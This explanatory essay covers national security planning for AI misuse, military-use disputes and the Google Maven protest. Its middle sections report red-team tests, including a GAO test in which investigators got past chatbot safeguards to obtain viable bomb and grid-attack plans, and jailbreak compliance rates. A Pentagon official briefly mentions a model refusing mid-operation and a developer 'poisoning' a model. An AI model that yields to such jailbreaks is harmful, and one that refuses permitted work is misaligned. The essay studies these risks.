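# Worst-case misuse of AI in national security planning, and ethical objections to military use

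## Misuse, worst cases and ethical objections: the basic ideas

Government planners have to work out the worst that a terrorist, a criminal or a rival state could do with a powerful AI model, and how to prevent it. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also want to use the same models, but some of the researchers, employees and companies who build them object to particular military uses. Preventing misuse and managing the government's own use are hard to separate because both require decisions about who may use a model and for what.

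A government may well conclude that a model is too dangerous for the public but too useful for its own forces to do without. The United States came close to that position in June 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, relayed a report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, was using the model Claude Mythos to attack computer systems. Its maker, the San Francisco company Anthropic, had warned earlier in the year that malicious hackers could use the model's ability to find software flaws as a weapon, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. In the same week as the NSA report, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a voluntary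 scheme for vetting the strongest models. Under it, developers give the government a model 30 days before any "trusted partners" get it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no date by which the public must get the model, so it might stay with the government and its partners for good. Nobody knows whether officials would use the scheme that way, though ten days after the executive order, an export-control order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer.

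### Terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the frontier, as usually defined, moves as models improve, so a rule for frontier models covers different models from year to year. The June order adds the category "covered frontier model", and the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models belong to it. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that as late as October 2026 the government had not published the resulting framework and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

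Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause serious harm, by outsiders, by a state or by its own government. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes it from malfunction, where a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. Almost everyone agrees on the central cases, such as releasing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. But if an agency buys commercial data on millions of citizens and uses a model to assemble it into profiles, and no statute forbids this, some people will call it misuse and others intelligence work.

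Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available tools, such as web search. To measure it, researchers set two groups the same task, give one the model and the other only the internet, and compare the results. For example, if 20% of novices completed a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 26% completed it with the model, the uplift would be six percentage points. A model can recite alarming facts and still give no uplift if those facts are easy to find online. Bengio and colleagues use a related term, marginal risk, for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

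Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harm. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Red-teaming is an authorised attempt to break a system or get harmful behaviour from it, so that its owners find the weaknesses before attackers do.

A usage policy is a set of contract terms that restrict what a customer may do with a model. Anthropic's policy bars customers from using its Claude models to "produce, modify, design, or illegally acquire weapons", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Such a policy is separate from a safeguard, since a customer can break a term while the software keeps working, and a safeguard can block a request that the contract allows. People on both sides of the disputes confuse the two.

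The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) wants contracts to allow "all lawful uses" of AI models. Under that term, only the law, not a supplier's rules, limits what the military does with a model. Red lines are uses that a company or its staff refuse to permit. Anthropic has two: lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

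### Four fears

The most familiar fear is that terrorists or criminals will use AI to carry out an attack they could not have managed alone. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, although the companies had not shown that they would. In computing, the fear is of large-scale break-ins. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described models that find unknown flaws, write working code to exploit them and run complex operations with minimal human input.

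Hostile states already employ trained biologists and hackers, so a model could help them more by adding speed and volume than by teaching them. Much of the evidence of such use comes from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues summarise the companies' security analyses, which indicate that groups associated with states use AI tools in cyber operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company shut down attacks sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party that tried to abuse Claude, and gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the party.

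Governments could also abuse AI against their own citizens, and Amodei gives the example of surveillance. US agencies can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could automatically combine those scattered records into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population. Officials could also abuse their control over who gets access to the models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials secretly name one political party a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but secret rules on access would make such favouritism hard to detect.

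Finally, the military, as a customer, fears that a supplier might withdraw or alter a tool in the middle of a war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described this fear on a podcast in March 2026. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he asked himself "what if this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" during an operation. Until shortly before the podcast, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings. Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model", for instance by training it to give false answers on purpose. He wanted several suppliers on identical terms, so that losing one would not matter much. The Pentagon also has a harsher option, the supply chain risk designation, a US government finding that shuts a supplier out of certain procurements on security grounds.

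A measure that addresses one of these fears can make another worse. Strict safeguards and a supplier's power to cut off customers are good protection against terrorists, but a commander does not want to depend on them. A contract that removes the supplier's limits reassures the commander, but it also removes one of the few checks on a government that uses the model against its own citizens. Officials who say they are planning for the worst case should therefore say whose worst case they mean.

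### Three decision rules

Worst-case planning means choosing measures based on the worst plausible outcome rather than the most likely one. It is one of several approaches, which are easier to compare when each is stated as a rule that a person could follow.

Under the rule of least expected harm, a planner multiplies the harm of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the lowest total. If outcome *i* has probability *p*ᵢ and harm *h*ᵢ, the total is Σ *p*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts the same as ten certain deaths.

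The rule of the best worst outcome, which decision theorists call minimax, uses no probabilities. The planner picks the option whose most harmful possible outcome is least bad. This is the closest of the three to worst-case planning, but worst-case planning considers only "plausible" disasters, so it still involves some probability, because somebody has to decide which disasters are too far-fetched to count.

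A planner can limit the probability of catastrophe by setting a level of harm and a maximum probability for it, rejecting every option that exceeds the maximum, and choosing among the rest on other grounds. Safety engineers have long worked this way. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

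Planners have no record of AI-assisted pandemics comparable to the millions of flights that aviation regulators can draw on. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) repeats a standard definition of "deep uncertainty", which exists when analysts do not know, or the parties cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. Least expected harm and the ceiling cannot be applied without those probabilities, but the best-worst-outcome rule can, which probably explains much of its appeal to security officials.

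Koessler and colleagues want companies to set ceilings on risk, mainly because a limit fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, once it has built a model, that whatever risk the model carries is acceptable. They concede that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and that a limit creates an incentive to produce low ones. As a compromise, they propose using the ceiling to work out which model capabilities would be too dangerous, and then testing for those capabilities, which is easier than estimating the risk itself.

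### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government must decide whether a developer may release a model openly or only to a restricted group. The government fears an attack that would kill 10,000 people. The probability of this attack is 0.1% a year under open release and 0.02% a year under restricted release. However, under restricted release, programmers outside the group would find and repair flaws in hospital and power-grid software more slowly, causing an expected 12 deaths a year. The government accepts at most a 0.05% yearly probability of an attack on this scale.

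| Rule | Open release | Restricted release | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least expected harm | 10 lives a year | 2 + 12 = 14 lives a year | Open release |
| Best worst outcome | 10,000 lives | About 10,012 lives | Hardly separates them |
| Ceiling of 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000: too high | 1 in 5,000: allowed | Restriction |

Two careful officials can therefore accept the same facts and give opposite advice. The official who counts expected deaths opposes restriction because it leads to four more expected deaths a year. The official with the ceiling accepts those deaths, and would presumably say that 10,000 deaths in one attack could bring war or a collapse of public order, which a count of the dead leaves out. The best-worst-outcome rule is close to useless here, since the attack remains possible either way. It helps only when some option makes the disaster impossible.

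The case for open release is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Expected harm would favour restriction if the yearly probability of an attack under open release were above 0.14% instead of 0.1%, if the attack would kill more than 15,000 people, or if slower repairs would cause fewer than eight deaths. Nobody can estimate the chance of a new kind of attack to within 0.04 percentage points. The finding that the model exceeds the ceiling is less sensitive to error, because the true probability under open release would have to be half the estimate for the model to pass. But a developer who wanted it to pass would only have to argue for 0.05%, which is the temptation Koessler and colleagues describe.

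Planners most easily forget the harm that restricting an AI model can do, because when people die in an attack through a flaw the model could have helped repair, nobody blames the model. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives called it dangerous to take away the best defensive tools without good reason. They added that Anthropic's models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. If they are right, restriction lowers the probability of an attack by less than it seems to, since attackers can use another model. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, held that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access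 after White House imposes limits*.

### Kinds of objection to military use

Few of the objectors in these disputes are pacifists. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepts 98 to 99% of the military's uses of AI. People object to the remaining uses for several kinds of reasons, which call for different answers.

One objection is that the models are unreliable. Amodei argues that frontier models are not dependable enough to run weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved, and that they would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He also thinks such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, so his objection would no longer apply if the technology improved. The main reply is that rivals will not hold back. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, quotes a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum's claim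 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as people intend.

Other objectors hold that some uses are wrong in themselves, however well the software works. Amodei calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and a more accurate model would make such surveillance worse. Some people object in the same way to any machine that decides to kill. Others reply that decisions about war and security belong to elected governments, not their suppliers. Michael called it "not democratic" for one company to add rules to those Congress has passed.

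Engineers often have a more personal objection, that building the tool makes them complicit in what others do with it. The usual reply is that refusing may leave the work to less careful firms. When the dispute with Anthropic grew serious, Michael did go to OpenAI, and the Pentagon also brought in xAI. But this reply is about consequences, and someone can refuse to take part in a wrong without claiming that refusing will prevent it. The reply also assumes that a replacement is ready, and Michael was alarmed because he found that the Pentagon had none.

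Another objection is that the law has not caught up with AI. This matters for the phrase "all lawful uses", because a promise to obey the law protects people only as far as the law does. Rosen notes that the Pentagon's requirement to test autonomous weapons rigorously is an internal directive, not a statute. She regards company usage policies as a poor stopgap for missing law. Michael answers that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" that went through the democratic process, and that changing them is up to Congress and the president.

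Finally, some critics object that military and government control of frontier models concentrates power. Just Security warns that the White House and a few large developers could form an alliance and decide between them who gets the best technology. The reply is that a company with a veto over military policy also holds concentrated power, and voters can't remove it as they can a president.

The appeal to elected government is the strongest of these replies, but it proves less than its users suggest. Amodei agrees that the Department of War makes military decisions and may choose another contractor, but he denies that Anthropic must sell a product for every purpose the law allows. A democracy can decide how to fight its wars without obliging each supplier to take part in all of them. But if only one supplier can do the job, its refusal starts to look like a veto, so the strength of the appeal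 depends largely on how easily the government can replace the firm.

### The gap in European law

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, offers no help to Europeans who object to military uses of AI. Article 2(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems that are put on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the body concerned is public or private. The Act's *Recital 24* gives the legal reasons, including that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states and that defence policy falls under public international law.

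The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so a general-purpose model that serves both hospitals and armies is still subject to the Act in its civilian uses. But national security, which the Act leaves out, is hard to distinguish in practice from ordinary public security, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, observes that a European laboratory in Anthropic's position, wanting to refuse a military use, would have no regulator to turn to and could rely only on its contract.

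## Testing whether AI models help people plan attacks

Unlike the officials in the worked example, real officials don't know how much open release would raise the chance of an attack, because nobody can observe it. Evaluators instead test related things: whether a model agrees to help an attacker, how accurate its help is, and how much better people do with the model than with a search engine. Willingness and accuracy are separate, since a model may refuse to discuss bombs despite knowing plenty of chemistry, or discuss them freely but get the chemistry wrong.

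### The GAO test

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested whether popular chatbots would help plan a terrorist attack. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI tools to threaten national security and cause economic harm. GAO released the results publicly on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

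After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to kill many people, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage. It picked the four most used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, and Grok from SpaceXAI) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people who knew little about AI. They planned to stop as soon as a platform gave them something that might work, or after 24 working hours if it had not. Each platform gave them such a result in less than 12 working hours.

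Each of the four platforms at some point refused a request, removed text or suspended the account. Prompts taken from published research failed on all four. The investigators then got past the safeguards with what GAO calls common techniques, which it did not publish. GAO labelled the platforms A to D and did not disclose which was which.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C | Platform D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
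| Method | Vehicle bomb | Vehicle bomb | Drone attack on the grid | Firearms attack on the grid |
| Target | A specific hotel | A specific convention centre | Specific substations | Specific substations |
| Timing | Exact date and time | Exact date and time | None | A season of the year |

Readers cannot rank the companies from this table, and adding their names would not help much. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators ran the experiment only once with each platform. Because the tasks also differed, there is no way to tell whether a platform helped because of weak safeguards, an easy scenario or chance.

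GAO judged all four plans viable. It consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department and, according to Brinsa, a director at an association of electric companies. Investigators visited suggested targets, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger any reporting requirement. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

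Still, nobody built a device, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step. It called a plan "viable" if someone with the information could probably put it into action, so traffic, bad weather or the police could still disrupt the attack. The plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions misplaced roads in one case and, in another, high walls that would have made the targets hard to see.

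GAO concedes that the information was not new, but says the platforms combined it into a plan within hours rather than weeks or months. The test could not establish this claim about uplift, because GAO's summary of its method mentions no second team that planned the same attacks with a search engine. The estimate of weeks or months may well be right, but GAO did not measure it.

### The companies' replies

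All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the spring. Google pointed out that the investigators had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI said it keeps working on safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail. It also said it could not verify GAO's findings, and FedScoop reports that it disputed the comparison between models.

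Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three, or under 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO still obtained a plan it considered usable.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose each prompt has an independent 1% chance of getting dangerous help. After 300 prompts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real prompts are not independent, since a tester learns from each refusal, but that probably favours the tester. Answers that look harmless individually can also add up to a plan. A company that grades each answer separately will therefore rate its safeguards more highly than someone who reads the whole conversation.

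One company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether safeguards or errors caused the deletions.

GAO's report makes observations but no recommendations, presumably because GAO normally addresses recommendations to federal agencies and this time it tested private companies. GAO calls misuse of the technology "a growing risk to national and economic security". Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, has promised to hold one of her first hearings on AI risks.

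### How to measure uplift

An uplift study needs a comparison group, which GAO's test lacked. The evaluator starts with a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what he wants to do and where he would probably get stuck. The study's result depends largely on the scenario chosen. A model that gives a virologist no new information might help a first-year student a great deal. A model that saves a professional hacker two days of coding might be no use to a beginner who cannot tell whether its code works.

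Next, the evaluator recruits people who resemble the imagined attacker and randomly assigns some to use the model and the rest to use only the internet. The two groups should then not differ systematically in skill or persistence, so the evaluator can attribute a large enough gap in their results to the model.

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a nerve agent or break into a real power station, so they have to use substitute tasks. Volunteers might write a plan for a dangerous experiment, grow a harmless microbe that requires similar techniques, or attack a simulated computer network. Written plans are easy to collect, but they don't show the handling mistakes and contaminated samples that cause beginners to fail in a laboratory. Practical work does show these problems, but it takes weeks and needs supervision.

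Specialists then mark the results, ideally without knowing which volunteers had access to the model. Their marking scheme needs to separate errors that would make a plan fail from cosmetic ones, because a well-written plan with one wrong temperature may be worthless, while a clumsy plan may work. It also helps to have two specialists mark the same work, because if they often disagree, the scores depend as much on who did the marking as on how well the volunteers did.

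In the invented example given earlier, 20% of novices complete a procedure with a search engine and 26% with a model. With *n* people in each group and success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the margin of error on the difference at the usual 95% confidence level is about 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]. For groups of 50, that is 16 percentage points, so the true uplift could plausibly be anything from minus 10 points, meaning that the model lowers the success rate, to plus 22. The evaluator would need around 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of six points.

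Few laboratories can train and supervise 1,500 novices, and a smaller study that finds no significant uplift does not show that there is none. This helps explain why AI companies say they cannot rule it out. Under the decision rules from the previous section, an official who minimises expected harm will use the middle of the study's range, six points, while a worst-case planner will use the top, 22 points.

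Estimating the real risk from the study requires further assumptions, most of which the study cannot test. Volunteers work office hours and have no wish to kill anyone, whereas a real attacker may spend a year on his plan. He may also be frightened, unstable or under surveillance. The evaluator has to guess how many such people there are and whether they would use this model or another. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time a long study is finished.

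### The American and British institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a team of government scientists, does much of the official testing in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic were already voluntarily giving it unreleased models when the Trump administration added Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft to the programme in 2026, according to Rozen and Godoy in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the companies agreed to supply versions with limited safeguards or none.

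Testing a model without safeguards gives an upper limit on the help available to someone who has defeated them. Given GAO's experience, this looks like a sensible worst case to plan for. But it doesn't measure how hard the safeguards are to defeat, so evaluators have to test those separately.

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) summarises the results. On a 32-step attack path, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the most capable American systems reached 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software. Four days after the assessment, Moonshot published the model's weights, the files that allow anyone with enough computing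 power to run it.

Those figures describe what a model can do without comparing it to a human group, so they do not measure uplift directly. A professional hacking unit can presumably finish all 32 steps without help. A beginner who would have stalled at step three gains a lot from a model that reaches step 17, unless the attack achieves nothing until the last step. An average also doesn't show how often the model completed all 32 steps, which a worst-case planner would most want to know.

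In an earlier CAISI evaluation of safeguards, from 2025, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of malicious requests that used jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American models, GovConExec reports. The gap is so wide that flaws in the method probably wouldn't account for it, although CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and the models are now old. Even an 8% compliance rate leaves many openings for someone who keeps trying, as GAO's investigators did.

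### Secret tests

Evaluators have good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A full account of a biological test, including the questions and correct answers, would help an attacker. Even from the scores alone, he could learn which model to use and which of its instructions to trust. Tests on nuclear weapons use information that governments already classify, and a cyber test on real systems may expose unrepaired flaws. The classified test for covered frontier models under the June 2026 executive order measures cyber abilities.

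Outsiders then have to trust the evaluators on whether the task resembled a real attack, how many attempts they allowed, where they set the pass mark, and whether they applied it equally to companies in and out of favour. The public learned of one classified exercise with Claude Mythos from an anonymous official and a senator. In the Associated Press report, the official says the model found flaws in secret systems within hours, while the senator says it broke into them.

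GAO's report has the same weakness in a milder form. It understandably withholds the prompts and the plans, so critics can't repeat the test. An evaluator could allow some checking without publishing either, for example by releasing the number of participants, the marking scheme and the margin of error, and by letting independent experts with security clearances inspect the rest.

### The counter-terrorism benchmark

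Hadley complains that the official programme has a gap. CAISI's agreements with the companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and officials assume that terrorism falls under one of these. But a vehicle bomb outside a hotel does not obviously fit any of them. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works against terrorist activity online. In July 2026 it published a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) to fill the gap.

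Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) reports on tests of 27 models using almost 2,500 prompts in total, or about 90 per model. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. The models refused outright 57% of the time. Another 15% of the time, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. Around a third of all responses gave what the organisation calls usable uplift over a web search.

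To compare the models with web search, the testers used software to run equivalent searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the models' answers. The automated searches replace the human comparison group in an uplift study. This method costs much less and shows whether a model's answer contains more than the web does, but not whether a novice could use the answer. Hadley reports that on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive topics, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave technically accurate operational instructions.

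The models were good at spotting dangers their developers had presumably anticipated. They refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about some other weapons. Compliance also depended heavily on the user's stated purpose, rising from 17% to 42% when the testers changed nothing else. Walsh drew a similar lesson from the GAO test, and told an interviewer that working out the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology".

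Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. Two models from the French company Mistral ranked near the bottom, as did two open models whose safeguards other people had removed. Those two open models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The overall figure of a third depends a good deal on which models the testers included. Of the 27, 23 were open-weight models, some of them small, whereas most people use the big closed chatbots. If each model received an equal share of the prompts, the two stripped models could account for as much as seven percentage points of that figure. On the other hand, the testers asked only once, even when a model refused, and covered only 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of misuse on their list. They call the result a floor, which seems fair for any one model but less so for the average across models.

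Other testers have found similar differences between chatbots. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes tests of ten chatbots in late 2025, with imaginary users planning school shootings, assassinations and bombings. The chatbots gave practical help about 75% of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, but Claude discouraged it in 76%. Yet Claude was one of the four platforms from which GAO obtained a plan. A good average is therefore useful to a company choosing a model for its customers, but it gives a security planner little assurance about a patient attacker.

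### What hostile users have asked for

AI companies can study real attackers instead of the invented ones that testers have to use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that its threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* lists cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

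The weapons cases look quite different from GAO's scenarios. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that users in China, Russia and Yemen asked Claude for software to design and develop weapons, or for help with intelligence gathering and procurement for weapons programmes. WDBO reports that someone also asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Trevithick (2026), in *Adversaries Using Claude AI To Target Americans And Develop Missiles*, considers the report a sign of what is to come. His title may overstate the users' success, since ABC News notes that those in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with Claude's help.

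People who write missile software are experts, and a study of students with a search engine would miss most of what they gain from an AI model. To measure that gain, an evaluator would have to time professional engineers on a realistic job, with and without the model. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that a year earlier the models would have been worse at a task such as optimising a drone or a missile's software. If so, uplift for experts has grown, but nobody can tell from a collection of cases how much.

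Anthropic's evidence has other limits. The company sees only its own users, cannot count the misusers it failed to catch, and decides which cases to publish. It had commercial reasons to look vigilant, particularly because it was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. But admitting that hostile states use its product is also bad publicity, so it isn't obvious whether the published cases overstate or understate the misuse.

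Some evidence about beginners comes from cyberattacks, which leave records. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to launch a widespread attack on poorly protected systems. The attacker reportedly used stolen passwords to get into several devices that had no second identity check. AI seems to have helped the attacker work at scale, but the break-ins also depended on the victims' weak security.

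### Is a plan an attack?

The main criticism of all these tests is that they do not show how likely anyone is to carry out an attack plan. GAO concluded that malicious actors who carried out the plans "could have caused grave harm". Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, whose argument Hadley summarises, argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They think many of the anticipated threats are hypothetical and come from worst-case reasoning. Terrorists have historically preferred tools that are cheap, simple and easy to get.

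Made-up numbers can illustrate the disagreement between the critics and the evaluators. Suppose a novice has to make a workable plan, obtain materials, build a device and deliver it unnoticed, and his chances of managing each stage are 50%, 20%, 10% and 50%. His overall chance of success is the product of these, or 1 in 200. If a model raises his chance of making a workable plan to 90%, his overall chance rises to about 1 in 110. He will still almost certainly fail, as the critics say, but the evaluators are also right that the danger has nearly doubled.

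But if novices could already make a workable plan 90% of the time with a search engine, even a perfect model would raise the overall chance by only a ninth. So the argument depends largely on where would-be attackers fail now. *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) argues that a lack of capability has historically held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive. That supports the evaluators, but it doesn't show whether the missing capability was planning, which chatbots are good at, or building, which still takes practice and nerve.

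A chatbot can also make an attacker easier to catch, because the company keeps records and may notice him. If using the model halved the novice's chance of going unnoticed, from 50% to 25%, his overall chance of success would drop back to about 1 in 220, slightly worse than without the model. Hadley's strong answer is that an open model stripped of its safeguards runs on a private computer, with no account, no records and no provider who can cut it off. It is also cheap and simple to use, which the critics themselves say terrorists like, so it ought to appeal to them.

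Hadley adds that critics focus too much on finding one decisive piece of information. Over a long conversation, a model can correct small mistakes, refine the choice of target and sustain the attacker's resolve. This would increase both the number of people who attempt attacks and their chance of success, and an uplift study with paid volunteers would not detect it. Hadley's argument is plausible, but so far few measurements support it.

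Actual attacks provide limited evidence of whether AI helps people plan them. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which someone used AI as practical help in terrorism or mass violence. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. But gunmen committed mass shootings long before chatbots existed, and knowing that an attacker used AI does not establish whether he would have failed without it.

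GAO may eventually provide some information on this. In a March 2026 letter published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), August Pfluger, who chairs a House subcommittee on counterterrorism, asked it for a separate review of how AI has changed what violent extremists can do. GAO accepted the request but told MeriTalk that the work would have to wait until staff were free (*Rep. Pfluger Warns of AI Threat, Seeks GAO Probe*).

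## Google's staff and its military contracts since 2018

Unlike a terrorist, who has to get past a chatbot's safeguards, an army can get access to AI by signing a contract. Engineers who object to what the army might do with their work have to persuade their employer to turn the contract down. Google's staff succeeded in 2018 with a drone project called Maven, but failed in 2026 when they opposed a much broader agreement.

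### What Project Maven did

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than the military's analysts could watch. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven in April 2017 to have software review some of it. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), gave the team drone video from the campaign against Islamic State as its first task. The software would detect objects in the footage, classify them and alert an analyst.

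The project's chief, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, said the team would start with 38 classes of object. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. He also said that AI would not select targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*.

Maven's early software was poor. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a book about Maven, said that the algorithms examined each frame of video separately. They might detect a truck in one frame and miss it in the next, so the labels flickered, and operators in Somalia soon stopped using them. Later, during a raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom no human analyst had seen. Even then, more than half of the detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military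 Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book by Kraus (2026).

Google joined in September 2017. Cukor had wanted DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, but Manson says he got no reply. He went instead to Google Cloud, which was looking for customers. Google Cloud began to supply the vision algorithms and what Cukor hoped would become a map display for commanders, "a kind of Google Earth for war" in Manson's words. Google worked through a Virginia contractor, ECS Federal, and The Intercept (2018) describes this arrangement as an attempt to conceal the contract.

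The dispute that followed was largely about how closely this software was tied to killing people. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'* records that Google called its work "non-offensive". The Intercept wrote that Maven would help analysts target bombing strikes better. Both descriptions are defensible, since the software only labelled objects, but officers could use the labels to decide what to bomb.

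### The staff letter

Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed the contract in March 2018, and Google employees circulated a letter of protest. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 people had signed it by early April, including dozens of senior engineers. The total later passed 4,000.

The signatories asked Google to cancel Maven at once and to adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018) reproduces their reasons. They considered it unacceptable to help with military surveillance that might have lethal results, and they denied that Google could "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology to third parties. Besides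 these objections to complicity, they made a business argument that didn't depend on any view about drones, warning that the contract would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent.

More than 700 academics signed a separate letter. Nearly a dozen employees resigned according to The Intercept, and at least a dozen according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018).

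Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, tried to calm the staff by telling them that the contract was worth only $9 million. But according to internal emails obtained by The Intercept (2018), Google's business development team had expected the revenue to start at $15 million a year and grow to $250 million.

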